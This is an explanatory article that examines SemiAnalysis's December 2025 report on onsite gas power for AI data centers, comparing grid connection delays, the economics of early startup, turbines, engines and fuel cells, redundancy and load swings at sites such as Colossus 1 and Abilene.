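# SemiAnalysis's 2025 report on onsite gas power for AI data centers

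## What the report argues and why AI companies build their own power plants

Onsite gas power means powering a data center with gas-fueled generators on its own grounds. Data centers have long kept diesel generators for emergencies, but in 2024 AI companies began using gas generators as their main power supply. Elon Musk's xAI was first, using rented turbines at its Memphis site, and OpenAI, Oracle and Meta followed over the next year and a half.

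*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) sets out to explain why AI companies build their own power plants. SemiAnalysis, a research firm best known for its work on chips and data centers, published the report in its newsletter on 30 December 2025. Its thesis is that power from a company's own plant often costs more than grid power, sometimes much more, but comes sooner, and that the revenue from an earlier start outweighs the extra cost. The free part covers the grid, the generators, the ways of arranging them and the factories that make them. It lists what generators cost to buy but gives no cost per unit of electricity for either onsite or grid power. The full costs of both, along with a comparison of manufacturers, are in the last part, which is only available to paying subscribers.

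SemiAnalysis has a stake in the subject because it sells the *Energy Model*, a workbook that tracks orders for onsite generators, among many other things. The workbook is priced separately from the newsletter and aimed at investors, power producers, utilities, data center developers and equipment makers. Many of the figures in the December report come from a sister product on data centers, so outsiders can't easily check them.

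### Some terms

One megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and one gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. New York City draws about 10 GW at its peak. A site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and utilities price electricity by the kWh. The industry measures a project's size in two ways that are easily confused. Nameplate capacity is the manufacturer's rating of a generator's maximum output under standard conditions. IT capacity is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other site loads. One campus in Shackelford County, Texas, pairs 1.4 GW of IT capacity with 2.3 GW of nameplate generation.

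Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that the meter sits where a site's wires meet the grid's. Generators on the customer's side of the meter are called "behind the meter". A site with such generators may still draw power from the grid, whereas an off-grid site has no working grid connection. Bridge power is onsite generation that supplies a data center until its grid connection arrives, after which the generators often stay as backup. Most of the sites in question plan to use some form of bridge power.

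### Why the grid is slow

Supply and demand on a grid have to match almost exactly every second, and a bad mismatch can black out millions of people, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. A utility therefore won't connect a very large customer or a new power plant until engineers have studied its effect on the network. In some places the network changes so fast that a study is out of date before engineers finish it.

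Developers then rushed to apply to several utilities at once, because they didn't know which would answer first. Each application takes time to study, which lengthens the wait and gives the next developer more reason to do the same. Pandey and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Their example is AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, which by mid-2024 had 35 GW of requests, 68% of them from customers who controlled no land to build on.

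The figure is fairly consistent with what the parent company, AEP, told PJM, which operates the regional grid that includes Ohio. AEP started with the 35 GW, kept only customers who had land and were ready to sign, and counted 60% of what they asked for (the minimum under the tariff), which left 6.7 GW. That implies that about 11 GW, or 32%, came from customers who met both conditions. Some of the other 68% may have had land but not been ready to sign. AEP also said it couldn't sign contracts without spare transmission and couldn't plan the transmission without signed contracts.

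In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered special terms for data centers. Applicants had to pay a non-refundable fee to stay in the queue, according to AEP (2025), and then commit to a 12-year contract. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* (2026) reports that more than 30 GW of requests fell to 13 GW when the fee came in, and to 5.6 GW of signed agreements by February 2026, on top of 12.2 GW that customers had signed earlier. An AEP Ohio manager told Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, that the rules were meant to separate "tire kickers" from real projects. The drop bears out the diagnosis of a queue full of speculation, and one rule cleared that part of the backlog in well under a year. But the rule did not add any power lines, and the newly signed projects have service dates as late as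 2030.

New power plants also have to wait in a queue to connect to the grid. The median wait was 60 months in 2025, up from 20 in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW of plants and storage waiting at the end of 2025, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by then and 75% had been withdrawn. The backlog is easing. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) put it at 1,919 GW by the end of June 2026 and reported shorter timelines.

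However, the five-year figure is the wait for a power plant, and Pandey and colleagues apply it to AI developers when they write that developers "cannot wait five years." The evidence on how long data centers wait is thinner and more anecdotal. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029. They say grid dates routinely slip toward 2030, while companies planning onsite plants mostly ask for 2027 or 2028. That is a delay of two or three years, which is still a long time in the AI industry.

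### The forecast of a full grid

The same June 2026 report includes a model of how much headroom the US grid has left. Headroom is the supply that grid operators can count on, minus peak demand and the reserves that planners require. Operators credit each plant only for what it can deliver when the system is under strain, so solar panels, which all fade at sunset, get credit for much less than their nameplate capacity. By this measure, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add about 15 GW of supply a year for all users. They expect new data centers to go from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. In their model, national headroom turns negative by 2027.

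Negative headroom means that reserves fall below target, not that the power goes out. PJM is already below target. Its auction for 2027/28 secured a reserve margin of 14.4% against a goal of 20%, a gap of roughly 6.5 GW. The model's input for new gas plants in 2026 is less than 10 GW, which is consistent with the 6.3 GW of planned additions listed by EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

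Others would put the supply figure higher. In mid-2026, energy investor Shayle Kann interviewed Eliahou Ontiveros on the Latitude Media podcast *Catalyst* and guessed that about 35 GW of dependable new capacity would be available in 2027 or 2028. Kann thought wires and transformers were the tighter limit, but granted that even with 35 GW, it would be hard to power 50 GW of new data centers a year. A company waiting for a grid connection faces much the same problem whether the shortage is of power plants or substations.

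### What six months are worth

The financial case rests on one multiplication. Pandey and colleagues put the revenue of an AI cloud, a business that rents out AI computers, at $10–12 million per megawatt per year. For a 200 MW data center that opens six months early:

200 MW × 0.5 years × $10–12 million = $1.0–1.2 billion

But onsite power costs more than grid power. At full load, the site uses 200,000 kW × 8,760 hours, or about 1.75 billion kWh a year, so each extra cent per kWh adds about $17.5 million a year. Even at a premium of ten cents per kWh, the six months of revenue would cover the extra cost for about six years.

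Electricity doesn't earn this revenue by itself, so the comparison of revenue with cost is incomplete without the cost of the data center. On *Catalyst*, Eliahou Ontiveros put the capital cost of a gigawatt of data center at about $50 billion, or $10 billion for 200 MW. If that cost is spread evenly over five years (an assumption, and too short a life for the buildings), depreciation is $1 billion every six months, about as much as the site takes in.

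The value of starting early therefore depends on whether the company could have delayed delivery of its computers. If it has already bought them and they would sit idle, nearly all of the $1.0–1.2 billion is a real loss, because the money is spent and the computers go out of date whether or not they are used. If it could have taken delivery six months later, it loses only that half-year's profit, plus any advantage its rivals gain. On these numbers, the profit is at most $200 million, before subtracting the cost of power and staff. The second case is a much weaker argument for a private power plant.

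The cents-per-kWh calculation also depends on an unstated assumption about how long the plant runs. Holbrook and colleagues put the typical cost of a plant for 1 GW of off-grid IT capacity at about $5 billion, which scales to about $1 billion for 200 MW. At full load, the capital cost is about 6 cents per kWh over ten years, but 57 cents over a single year of bridge power, which cancels the entire gain. A short bridge makes sense only if the company rents the machines or can reuse them as backup or at another site.

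Holbrook and colleagues make the much bolder claim that inference, the running of finished models for paying users, can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt per year at gross margins above 90%, so that Anthropic or a rival earns back a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. The arithmetic is correct, since $90 billion a year is about $247 million a day, but it attributes all of the profit to the power plant. Including the $50 billion for everything else lengthens the payback period to about seven months, and using the older revenue figure would change it too.

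| Income per GW per year | Time to equal the power plant ($5 billion) | Time to equal the whole site ($55 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $10–12 billion (cloud rental revenue) | 5–6 months | 4.6–5.5 years |
| $90 billion (gross profit on inference) | 20 days | about 7 months |

The rows probably differ so much because they describe different sellers. The model developer collects money from users and uses some of it to pay the cloud company rent on computers. A 90% margin on $100 billion leaves $10 billion for costs, which is close to a year's rent on a gigawatt at the December rate. If the figures fit together this way, the seven-month estimate counts the computers twice and is too pessimistic.

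The $100 billion figure may also be too optimistic. It applies to computers that serve paying users all the time, but AI companies use much of their capacity to train new models, which earns nothing right away. They would also have to find customers at today's prices for each additional gigawatt. Only three months earlier, SemiAnalysis had put the figure at "tens of billions" per gigawatt.

The power plant accounts for about a tenth of the project's capital cost, so doubling its price adds 9% to the cost of the site. Waiting for a grid connection can leave the other nine-tenths of the investment idle.

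### Does the grid lack room?

Tim Hade and Jigar Shah think the premise is wrong, and they criticized the June forecast in the summer of 2026 on *Open Circuit*, another Latitude Media podcast. Hade argued that the US grid runs at 30–40% of its capacity on average because utilities built it for a few peak hours. He said the existing grid could carry far more if data centers cut their demand in those hours, or if nearby homes and businesses used batteries to cut theirs. He cited an estimate that the grid has room for another 300 GW, from Amit Narayan, the founder of GridCare, a company that finds unused grid capacity for utilities.

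This is consistent with the SemiAnalysis forecast, because headroom in the model means the capacity left at peak demand. The average also somewhat overstates how much spare power is available. Part of the unused 60–70% is solar and wind capacity that operators can't turn up on demand, and a site can't use spare power from elsewhere without the lines to carry it.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that flexible demand could easily free up tens of gigawatts. They are cautious about the near term because commercial and regulatory obstacles slow its adoption, and they leave the details to a later report. Hade objected that one can't infer a boom in onsite plants from a full grid without first estimating how much capacity flexible demand would free up. The objection is fair, because the forecast depends on the size of the shortfall.

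Shah spoke of data centers leaving the grid for 200 or 300 hours a year. By SemiAnalysis's own measure, a 200 MW site that shut down completely for 300 hours would lose about 3.4% of its annual revenue, or $70–80 million, and less if batteries or generators kept it running. That is much less than the site would earn by connecting six months sooner. The disagreement is over whether a utility will offer an earlier connection in exchange for this flexibility, and on what terms.

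Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers* (2026) found only a handful of flexible data center projects in the US. In one, an Oracle data center in Phoenix cut its power consumption by 25% at peak hours by slowing some of its computing. In another, Aligned Data Centers agreed to install a 31 MW battery in Oregon and expected to open two years ahead of schedule as a result. PJM's independent market monitor called flexibility a "regulatory fiction" so long as nobody has binding authority to make data centers cut back. Inference is also harder to pause than training, because users are waiting for answers.

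The rules have since begun to change. In June 2026 the board of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, approved a type of connection for customers whose demand it can reduce in real time. In July MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid, said it would develop faster studies for large customers and a non-firm service option, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. A developer choosing a site in 2026 couldn't yet count on either, which favors SemiAnalysis's view for the next year or two and Hade's after that.

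Everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Hade is a senior vice president at Voltus, which makes its money by pooling customers' flexible demand, and Shah invests in clean energy. SemiAnalysis sells data on the onsite power market to that market's suppliers. All three agree that the gas generators will be installed, because companies have already bought them. Shah would connect the sites to the grid and run the generators only during the few hundred hours when the grid is most strained.

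## Turbines, engines and fuel cells compared

Nearly all onsite power plants use gas turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. All three run on natural gas but differ in price, fuel use, maintenance and delivery time.

### How the machines work

A gas turbine draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades. The spinning blades turn a shaft that drives the compressor and a generator. Hotter gas yields more electricity from the same fuel but requires more expensive parts.

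An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. The manufacturer lengthens the shaft, attaches a generator and adds mufflers. GE Vernova's LM2500 (34 MW) and LM6000 (57 MW) dominate this market. Industrial turbines work the same way but are built for stationary use. They are simpler and run cooler, so they cost less to service but burn more fuel per kWh and start more slowly. The turbines that xAI rented in Memphis are 16 MW industrial models made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary.

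A reciprocating engine works like a car engine but is much larger. Burning gas pushes pistons, which turn a crankshaft and a generator. High-speed engines run at about 1,500 revolutions per minute and produce 3–5 MW each. Medium-speed engines run at about half that speed, produce 7–20 MW and wear more slowly. An 11 MW engine can be more than 45 feet long. Pandey and colleagues note that engines are more efficient than turbines at 50–80% of full output and lose less power in hot weather, which is an advantage in Texas.

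A solid-oxide fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons on one side of a ceramic layer and becomes oxide ions. The ions cross the ceramic and react with hydrogen from the gas, forming water and releasing the electrons, which flow back through an outside circuit as electric current. The carbon in the gas leaves as carbon dioxide, but because nothing burns, the cells emit very little of the other pollution that complicates air permits.

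Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers order. It assembles stacks of about 1 kW into 65 kW modules, and five modules into a 325 kW generator. A 200 MW plant would need about 615 of these generators, or roughly 200,000 stacks.

A combined-cycle plant uses a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam in a boiler, and the steam drives a second turbine. The best of these plants turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, which is 50–80% more than a gas turbine alone gets from the same fuel.

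### Prices and waiting times in December 2025

Pandey and colleagues gave the following figures in their December 2025 report. The all-in cost includes installation as well as the machine.

| Machine | Unit size | Cold start to full output | Installation | All-in cost per kW | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
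| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | about 20 minutes | weeks | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| High-speed engine | 3–5 MW | about 10 minutes | weeks, if truck-mounted | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Medium-speed engine | 7–20 MW | about 10 minutes | up to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Solid-oxide fuel cell | 325 kW | not published | weeks | $3,000–4,000 | not given |
| Large combined-cycle plant | hundreds of MW | 30 minutes or more | 24–30 months | not given | factory orders into 2028–2029 |

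Start-up time matters most for a plant that will later serve as backup. A machine that reaches full output within ten minutes can replace many of the diesel generators a data center would otherwise buy. An industrial turbine needs supplementary power from batteries or diesel for the first 20 minutes. Bloom doesn't advertise a start-up time, which Pandey and colleagues take as a sign that its fuel cells are too slow for emergency backup.

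Fuel cells cost about twice as much per kilowatt as any other option priced in the table. Turbines and engines are so close in price that a buyer would have little reason to choose between them on price alone.

### What changed in 2026

The wait for gas turbines got longer. Wood Mackenzie's *AI, power and the new geopolitics of energy* put the lead time at 243 weeks, or 4.7 years, in the second quarter of 2025. By April 2026 the firm was describing waits of six years, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). Wood Mackenzie counted 110 GW of orders worldwide at the end of 2025, against factory capacity of 60–70 GW a year. By July 2026 GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026).

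Those averages include the very large turbines that utilities buy, so they don't contradict the 12–36 months in the table. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026) summarizes a closer comparison, a Reuters report of November 2026 in which Dan Poole of ReflowX said that new 14.5 MW units from Solar Turbines would take five years to arrive. That is two years longer than the top of the December range for industrial turbines. But it is only one quote, from someone who was describing the sale of used machines.

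Prices rose too. In the same Reuters report, the consultancy Aurora Energy Research put new turbines at $2,000–2,500 per kW, 25–33% above the December range for small turbines if both figures cover the same items. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, reported a larger increase after GE Vernova's October earnings call. The two estimates probably cover different machines and periods, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

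Used turbines in good condition now sell for $1,500–1,700 per kW, roughly what a new industrial turbine cost a year earlier. Some buyers also resell their places in the factory queue. Holbrook and colleagues found one that sold for 16% above the fixed price, or 46% above with all costs included. It saved the buyer up to several years of waiting.

Another way around the queue is to build turbines from the cores of airliner engines. According to TechSpot, ProEnergy sells 50 MW units based on the engine that once powered Boeing 747s, although it now makes more of the components from scratch. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI companies, ordered 13 ProEnergy turbines in April 2026, totaling 650 MW. An analyst at Rystad Energy told the New York Times that jet-based units can get a data center running in 24 months (Сизов, 2026, *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення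 старі реактивні двигуни*).

The clearest change for engines is the growth in orders. The December report listed 800 MW of US data center contracts for Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, and by November 2026 the company had about 3 GW. Holbrook and colleagues attribute the wider shift toward engines to the turbine shortage. Utilities compete for turbines but buy few engines, so more of the engine factories' output is available to data centers.

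Hood (2026) reported in *Hydrogen fuel cell news* that Bloom had begun selling pre-wired modules that reduce onsite installation time by more than 40%. Installation already took only weeks, so the modules do little for a buyer who is waiting for the factory to deliver.

### What a kilowatt-hour costs

A rough comparison of cost per kWh needs only fuel and capital. The fuel cost is the price of gas multiplied by the heat rate, which is the fuel energy a machine burns per kWh, in British thermal units (BTU). The capital cost is the cost per kilowatt multiplied by an annual charge rate and divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

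Suppose that gas costs $4 per million BTU and the annual charge is 10%, about what it takes to repay a 20-year loan at just under 8% interest. For a turbine that costs $1,850 per kW and burns 9,500 BTU per kWh:

Fuel: 9,500 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.8 cents

Capital: $1,850 × 10% ÷ 8,760 = 2.1 cents

The same calculation for the other machines gives:

| Machine | Cost per kW | Heat rate (BTU/kWh) | Fuel | Capital | Total per kWh |
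|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | $1,850 | 9,500 | 3.8¢ | 2.1¢ | 5.9¢ |
| Engine | $1,850 | 8,500 | 3.4¢ | 2.1¢ | 5.5¢ |
| Fuel cell | $3,500 | 6,500 | 2.6¢ | 4.0¢ | 6.6¢ |

The heat rates are plausible. A kWh contains 3,412 BTU, so a combined-cycle plant at 60% efficiency burns about 5,700 BTU per kWh. If that is 50–80% better than a turbine alone, the turbine burns between 8,500 and 10,200. The engine figure follows from a gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe, in which 150 million cubic feet a day is enough for about 750 MW of engines. For fuel cells, Pandey and colleagues give 6,000–7,000. According to 商傳媒's *應對資料中心電力告急 Equinix 攜手 Bloom Energy 部署逾百千瓦燃料電池* (2026), a 5.95 MW Bloom project in Carteret, New Jersey, is 53.3% efficient, which works out to 6,400.

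The ranking depends on the $4 gas price, which is just a round number. Each extra dollar adds 0.95 cents to the turbine's cost but only 0.65 cents to the fuel cell's, so the fuel cell becomes cheaper once gas costs more than about $6.30. At a turbine price of $2,250 per kW, the middle of the November 2026 range, the turbine's total rises to 6.4 cents, which removes most of its cost advantage if Bloom hasn't raised its own prices.

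By this calculation, turbines and engines are cheaper than grid power in Texas, and fuel cells cost about the same. Industrial customers there pay about 6.6 cents per kWh on average, according to the COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a University of Texas white paper. This comparison seems to contradict SemiAnalysis's claim that onsite power usually costs more than grid power.

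The calculation understates costs because it assumes every machine runs at full output all year. A real plant has spare machines, and its load varies. If the plant delivers 60% of its nameplate capacity on average, the turbine's cost rises to 7.3 cents and the fuel cell's to 9.3. Those figures assume that heat rates stay the same, but turbines burn more fuel per kWh at partial load.

The report omits a possible advantage of fuel cells. They produce direct current, which computer chips also use, but a conventional site converts the power to alternating current and back again. Bloom has introduced an 800-volt design that supplies direct current and removes some of these conversions. Williams (2026) reported in *800 VDC Data Center Power* that the design is meant to save billions of dollars in large data centers. The saving would be in the building's electrical equipment, so the generator's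 price wouldn't reflect it.

### Maintenance

The calculation also leaves out maintenance, historically the biggest weakness of fuel cells. A stack lasts five or six years before Bloom has to replace and refurbish it, so a 200 MW plant with 200,000 stacks would average about 100 replacements a day. Pandey and colleagues estimate that these replacements account for about 65% of the cost of servicing the cells, but Bloom keeps most of the numbers private. Every $500 per kW that a new set of stacks costs would add about 1 cent per kWh over their life, which is more than the 0.7-cent gap between the fuel cell and the turbine.

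Equinix, which rents out data center space, has the longest record of using fuel cells at data centers. It installed its first Bloom system in 2015, and by early 2025 it had 72 MW in operation and contracts for 104 MW across 19 sites, 商傳媒 reported. In 2017 it signed a 15-year power purchase contract for 37 MW of the cells. Over that period the cells will need at least two sets of replacement stacks, which the seller normally pays for under such a contract. Bloom's chief executive, K.R. Sridhar, says the newest generation is available 99.9% of the time.

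The Equinix sites are good evidence that the technology works, but they average only about 5 MW each. The largest solid-oxide plants in operation in December 2025 were in the tens of megawatts. Google plans to install 900 MW of Bloom cells in Wyoming, and nobody has yet had to replace stacks on that scale.

Engine plants need frequent maintenance because they have so many engines. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 2 GW plant with 500 engines of 5 MW, each due for minor service every 2,000 running hours. If all 500 run nonstop, the plant needs about 2,190 services a year, or 42 a week. But 400 engines are enough to produce 2 GW, and if the other 100 are spares, the number falls to about 34 a week. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County already has a fleet of this size, with more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW.

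Holbrook and colleagues also cite a Caterpillar schedule for larger jobs, with an overhaul of the top end of the engine after 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 8,000 hours a year, these are due after two and a half years and ten years. A fleet of 500 engines on that schedule would need about 200 top-end overhauls a year, or four a week.

Engines need maintenance more often than turbines, but the work is predictable, and servicing one engine removes only a fraction of a percent of the plant's capacity. Overhauling a turbine can mean replacing its whole core. Some vendors keep spare cores to swap in while they repair the old one elsewhere.

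### Why the most efficient plant loses

A combined-cycle plant has lower fuel costs than every turbine and engine in the table. It uses 5,700 BTU per kWh, so with gas at $4 per million BTU, its fuel costs 2.3 cents per kWh, compared with 3.8 cents for a turbine alone. That difference would save a 200 MW data center running at full load about $27 million a year.

The problem with large turbines is how long they take to deploy. The core of one weighs 300–500 tons and travels by special barge, rail car or trailer. After the turbine arrives, the plant takes another 24–30 months to build and test, so a customer who reserves a turbine for 2031 may not have power until 2033. Small turbines take only weeks to install.

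Two extra years without power would cost a 200 MW site $4–4.8 billion in revenue at SemiAnalysis's rates, equal to at least about 150 years of fuel savings. The actual loss would be smaller if the company could have delayed buying its computers. But even at a profit of $50 million per half-year, a quarter of the maximum estimated earlier, the delay would cost $200 million, or more than seven years of fuel savings. Those savings would also have to cover the extra cost of the steam equipment, so breaking even would take longer.

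Water use can also be an obstacle for combined-cycle plants. In the COMPASS comparison for West Texas, they used more water per unit of electricity than wind or solar, with or without batteries.

Pandey and colleagues describe a growing number of projects that start on small turbines or engines and keep them as backup once a combined-cycle plant is ready. Developers can also add a steam turbine to small gas turbines, but this slows startup (to 30–60 minutes for aeroderivatives).

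### Does delivery matter more than specifications?

Pandey and colleagues say the supplier that can take new orders and deliver soon tends to win, "regardless of most other specs". Their best example is Socrates South, a 200 MW power plant that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio. It combines 15 turbines of three different models with 15 small engines, a mix that makes maintenance harder because each model needs its own parts and procedures. Crusoe went further and ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that was still testing the engine.

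The growth of engine orders in 2026 also fits the claim, but it is weaker evidence because engines have technical advantages at partial load and in hot places, so some buyers may have wanted them anyway. SemiAnalysis tracks the orders suppliers won but has published nothing comparable on the bids they lost. Data on lost bids would help separate the two explanations.

Buyers on the resale market pay a 46% premium for turbine slots when they could order engines instead, which suggests that they care about specifications as well as delivery dates. But some of these buyers may be utilities, or companies whose sites already have permits and designs for turbines.

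Pollution is the clearest exception. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico dropped a plan for dozens of turbines in April 2026 and switched to Bloom fuel cells after trouble with its air permits. Nebius, an AI cloud company, replaced the combustion generators in its first US onsite power project with 328 MW of Bloom cells, citing faster deployment and easier permitting. In these cases a technical specification decided the order because it affected when the site could open. SemiAnalysis's remark is more accurate if "delivery" means the date the power comes on rather than the date the machines arrive.

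## Keeping a data center running without the grid

The US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves roughly six hours of outages a year. When one power plant fails, thousands of others can replace its output. An off-grid data center has only its own plant, so the owner has to buy extra machines as backup. Pandey and colleagues call this need for backup the main reason onsite power usually costs more than grid power.

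### Spare machines

Vendors recommend enough spare capacity to keep running if one machine suddenly fails ("N+1"), and preferably enough to do so while another is down for maintenance ("N+1+1"). Pandey and colleagues describe two N+1+1 plants, each for a data center that draws 200 MW including cooling.

The first plant has 26 engines of 11 MW, or 286 MW in all. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of full output and three stand by. If one fails, the other 22 rise to about 83% and carry the whole load.

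The second has nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, or 270 MW in all. Seven run at about 95% to save fuel. If one fails, the other six can produce only 180 MW, so the site is 20 MW short until the eighth turbine starts, which takes 5–10 minutes. Batteries can fill the gap, or the data center can slow some of its computers. The owner could also keep eight turbines running at 83%, since any seven can carry the load, but that would burn more fuel.

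A plant with many small machines is also less likely to run short. Suppose each machine is broken 5% of the time, the top of an illustrative range in *Dark Gigawatts*, a July 2026 review by the infrastructure risk analysis firm Occam Edge. If failures are independent, three or more of the nine turbines will be down for about 73 hours a year, leaving the plant short of 200 MW. If each turbine is broken 3% of the time, that falls to 17 hours. The engine plant runs short only when eight or more engines are down, which at 5% would happen for about 15 minutes a year.

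Real plants would do worse than this because the calculation leaves out planned maintenance and anything that stops many machines at once, such as a loss of gas pressure.

### Hot weather

Manufacturers rate turbines at 59°F. Hot air is thinner, so less of it passes through the turbine and output falls. Occam Edge cites vendor data showing a loss of 5–10% for every 18°F rise, so an aeroderivative turbine produces about a quarter less than its rating at 113°F. At that temperature, the nine turbines produce about 202 MW, just enough for the load.

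Pandey and colleagues say a hot site may need 10 or 11 turbines. At 113°F, eleven are enough because any nine can carry the load, which leaves two spare. The site can manage with ten as long as each has lost no more than about 17% of its output.

The nine-turbine plant loses part of its reserve on much milder days. With two turbines out, each of the other seven has to produce 28.6 MW, so a 5% loss of output to heat would leave the plant short. According to vendor figures, output drops that much at a temperature between 68 and 76°F.

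### Four sites

| Site | Onsite generators | Load | Grid connection | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis (xAI) | Rented turbines and truck-mounted engines, later with batteries | 100,000 AI chips at first | Yes, since 2025 | Running |
| Abilene, Texas (Crusoe, for Oracle and OpenAI) | 10 turbines, 360 MW | 200 MW in the first phase | Yes | Running since September 2025 |
| Socrates South, Ohio (Williams, for Meta) | 15 turbines and 15 engines, 306 MW | 200 MW | None planned | Under construction in December 2025 |
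| Shackelford County, Texas (Vantage, for Oracle and OpenAI) | More than 500 engines, 2.3 GW | 1.4 GW of IT capacity | None | About to start in September 2026 |

xAI built Colossus 1 in four months. It rented the turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and used 34 truck-mounted engine units from VoltaGrid, a company that builds and runs power plants for data centers. The site was for training, and large training clusters fail so often for other reasons that xAI could do without diesel backup and most of the spare machines.

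By June 2025 Colossus 1 was drawing 150 MW from the grid, less than a year after xAI applied for the connection. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, attribute this speed to xAI's agreement to cut demand at peak times. Anthropic now buys computing from the site, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*.

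Abilene is a less clear example of bridge power. Pandey and colleagues present it as one, but Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects, reports that Crusoe says the site draws mainly on the Texas grid. Crusoe plans eight buildings there (Crusoe, 2025). Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion in March 2026 and Microsoft took the capacity.

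Occam Edge found that Crusoe had registered twelve turbines at Abilene in August 2024 and cut the number to ten in January 2025. Crusoe also raised the rating of one model from 35 to 38 MW, and raised the expected use of the other from 5,880 to 8,760 hours a year, which is every hour of the year. A plant that needs all its turbines all the time has no spares. But air permits often assume the maximum possible running time, so Crusoe may only have wanted the option of running the turbines constantly. The site also has the grid as backup.

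At Socrates South, the turbines carry the steady load and the engines start when a turbine fails. Together, the 15 engines produce 46.5 MW, just enough to replace the two largest turbines, which produce 23 MW each. The plant has 53% more capacity than its load, compared with 43% and 35% in the two examples above. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Meta had designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid.

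Shackelford's generators exceed its IT capacity by 64%, an even larger margin, but Pandey and colleagues say that a Texas site needs 1.4–1.5 times its IT capacity at peak, with most of the extra going to cooling. That leaves 10–17% for failures and maintenance, or 200–340 MW, which is about 47–80 engines. If 5% of the engines were broken at any moment, about 27 would be down, so a modest percentage of spare capacity is enough in a fleet this large.

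### Power swings within a second

Training uses thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. They all calculate at once, then pause to exchange results or save their progress, so the site's power draw rises and falls. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training a model on a cluster of about 30 MW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Inference causes smaller swings because users send requests at different times.

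Fossil-fuel generators change their output by 5–50 MW a minute, so even a fast one needs 24 seconds to follow a 20 MW jump. Until it catches up, the extra energy comes from the momentum of the spinning machines, known as inertia. This slows the machines, and the frequency of the current falls below the standard 60 cycles per second. If it falls too far, safety equipment disconnects the load or the generators. An off-grid site has only a few machines to absorb the jump, while the grid spreads it across a huge number.

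At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The swings twisted the shafts between the turbines and their generators back and forth, which wore them out faster. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

For comparison, Occam Edge cites a study by the equipment maker Vertiv in which load changes reaching the generators had to stay near 1% per second. For a 200 MW plant, that is 2 MW per second.

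There are several ways to smooth the load:

- **Synchronous condensers** are large motors that spin with nothing attached. They add inertia and steady the voltage for a few seconds. A gigawatt site would need about $10–20 million worth, by one estimate.
- **Flywheels** store energy in a heavy spinning rotor and can supply or absorb power for 5–30 seconds.
- **Batteries** react as fast as the load changes and can run for hours. At 2024 prices, a gigawatt of two-hour batteries would cost $380–800 million.
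- **Dummy calculations** keep the GPUs busy during pauses. They need no new equipment but waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year at a gigawatt site.

Nvidia also builds capacitors into its newest server racks. In Nvidia's own test, the capacitors cut one rack's peak power draw by up to 30%.

Batteries can wear out quickly in this role, and *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that some operators have had to replace them within months or even weeks. Batteries also can't fully replace spinning machines. A circuit breaker trips when a short circuit causes a surge of current. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but batteries and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker.

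### Do fuel cells need extra equipment?

In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues relayed Bloom's claim that its fuel cells need no extra equipment to handle load swings. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues reported that the cells rely on supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it quickly. The supercapacitors cover a sudden jump in load while the cells raise their output.

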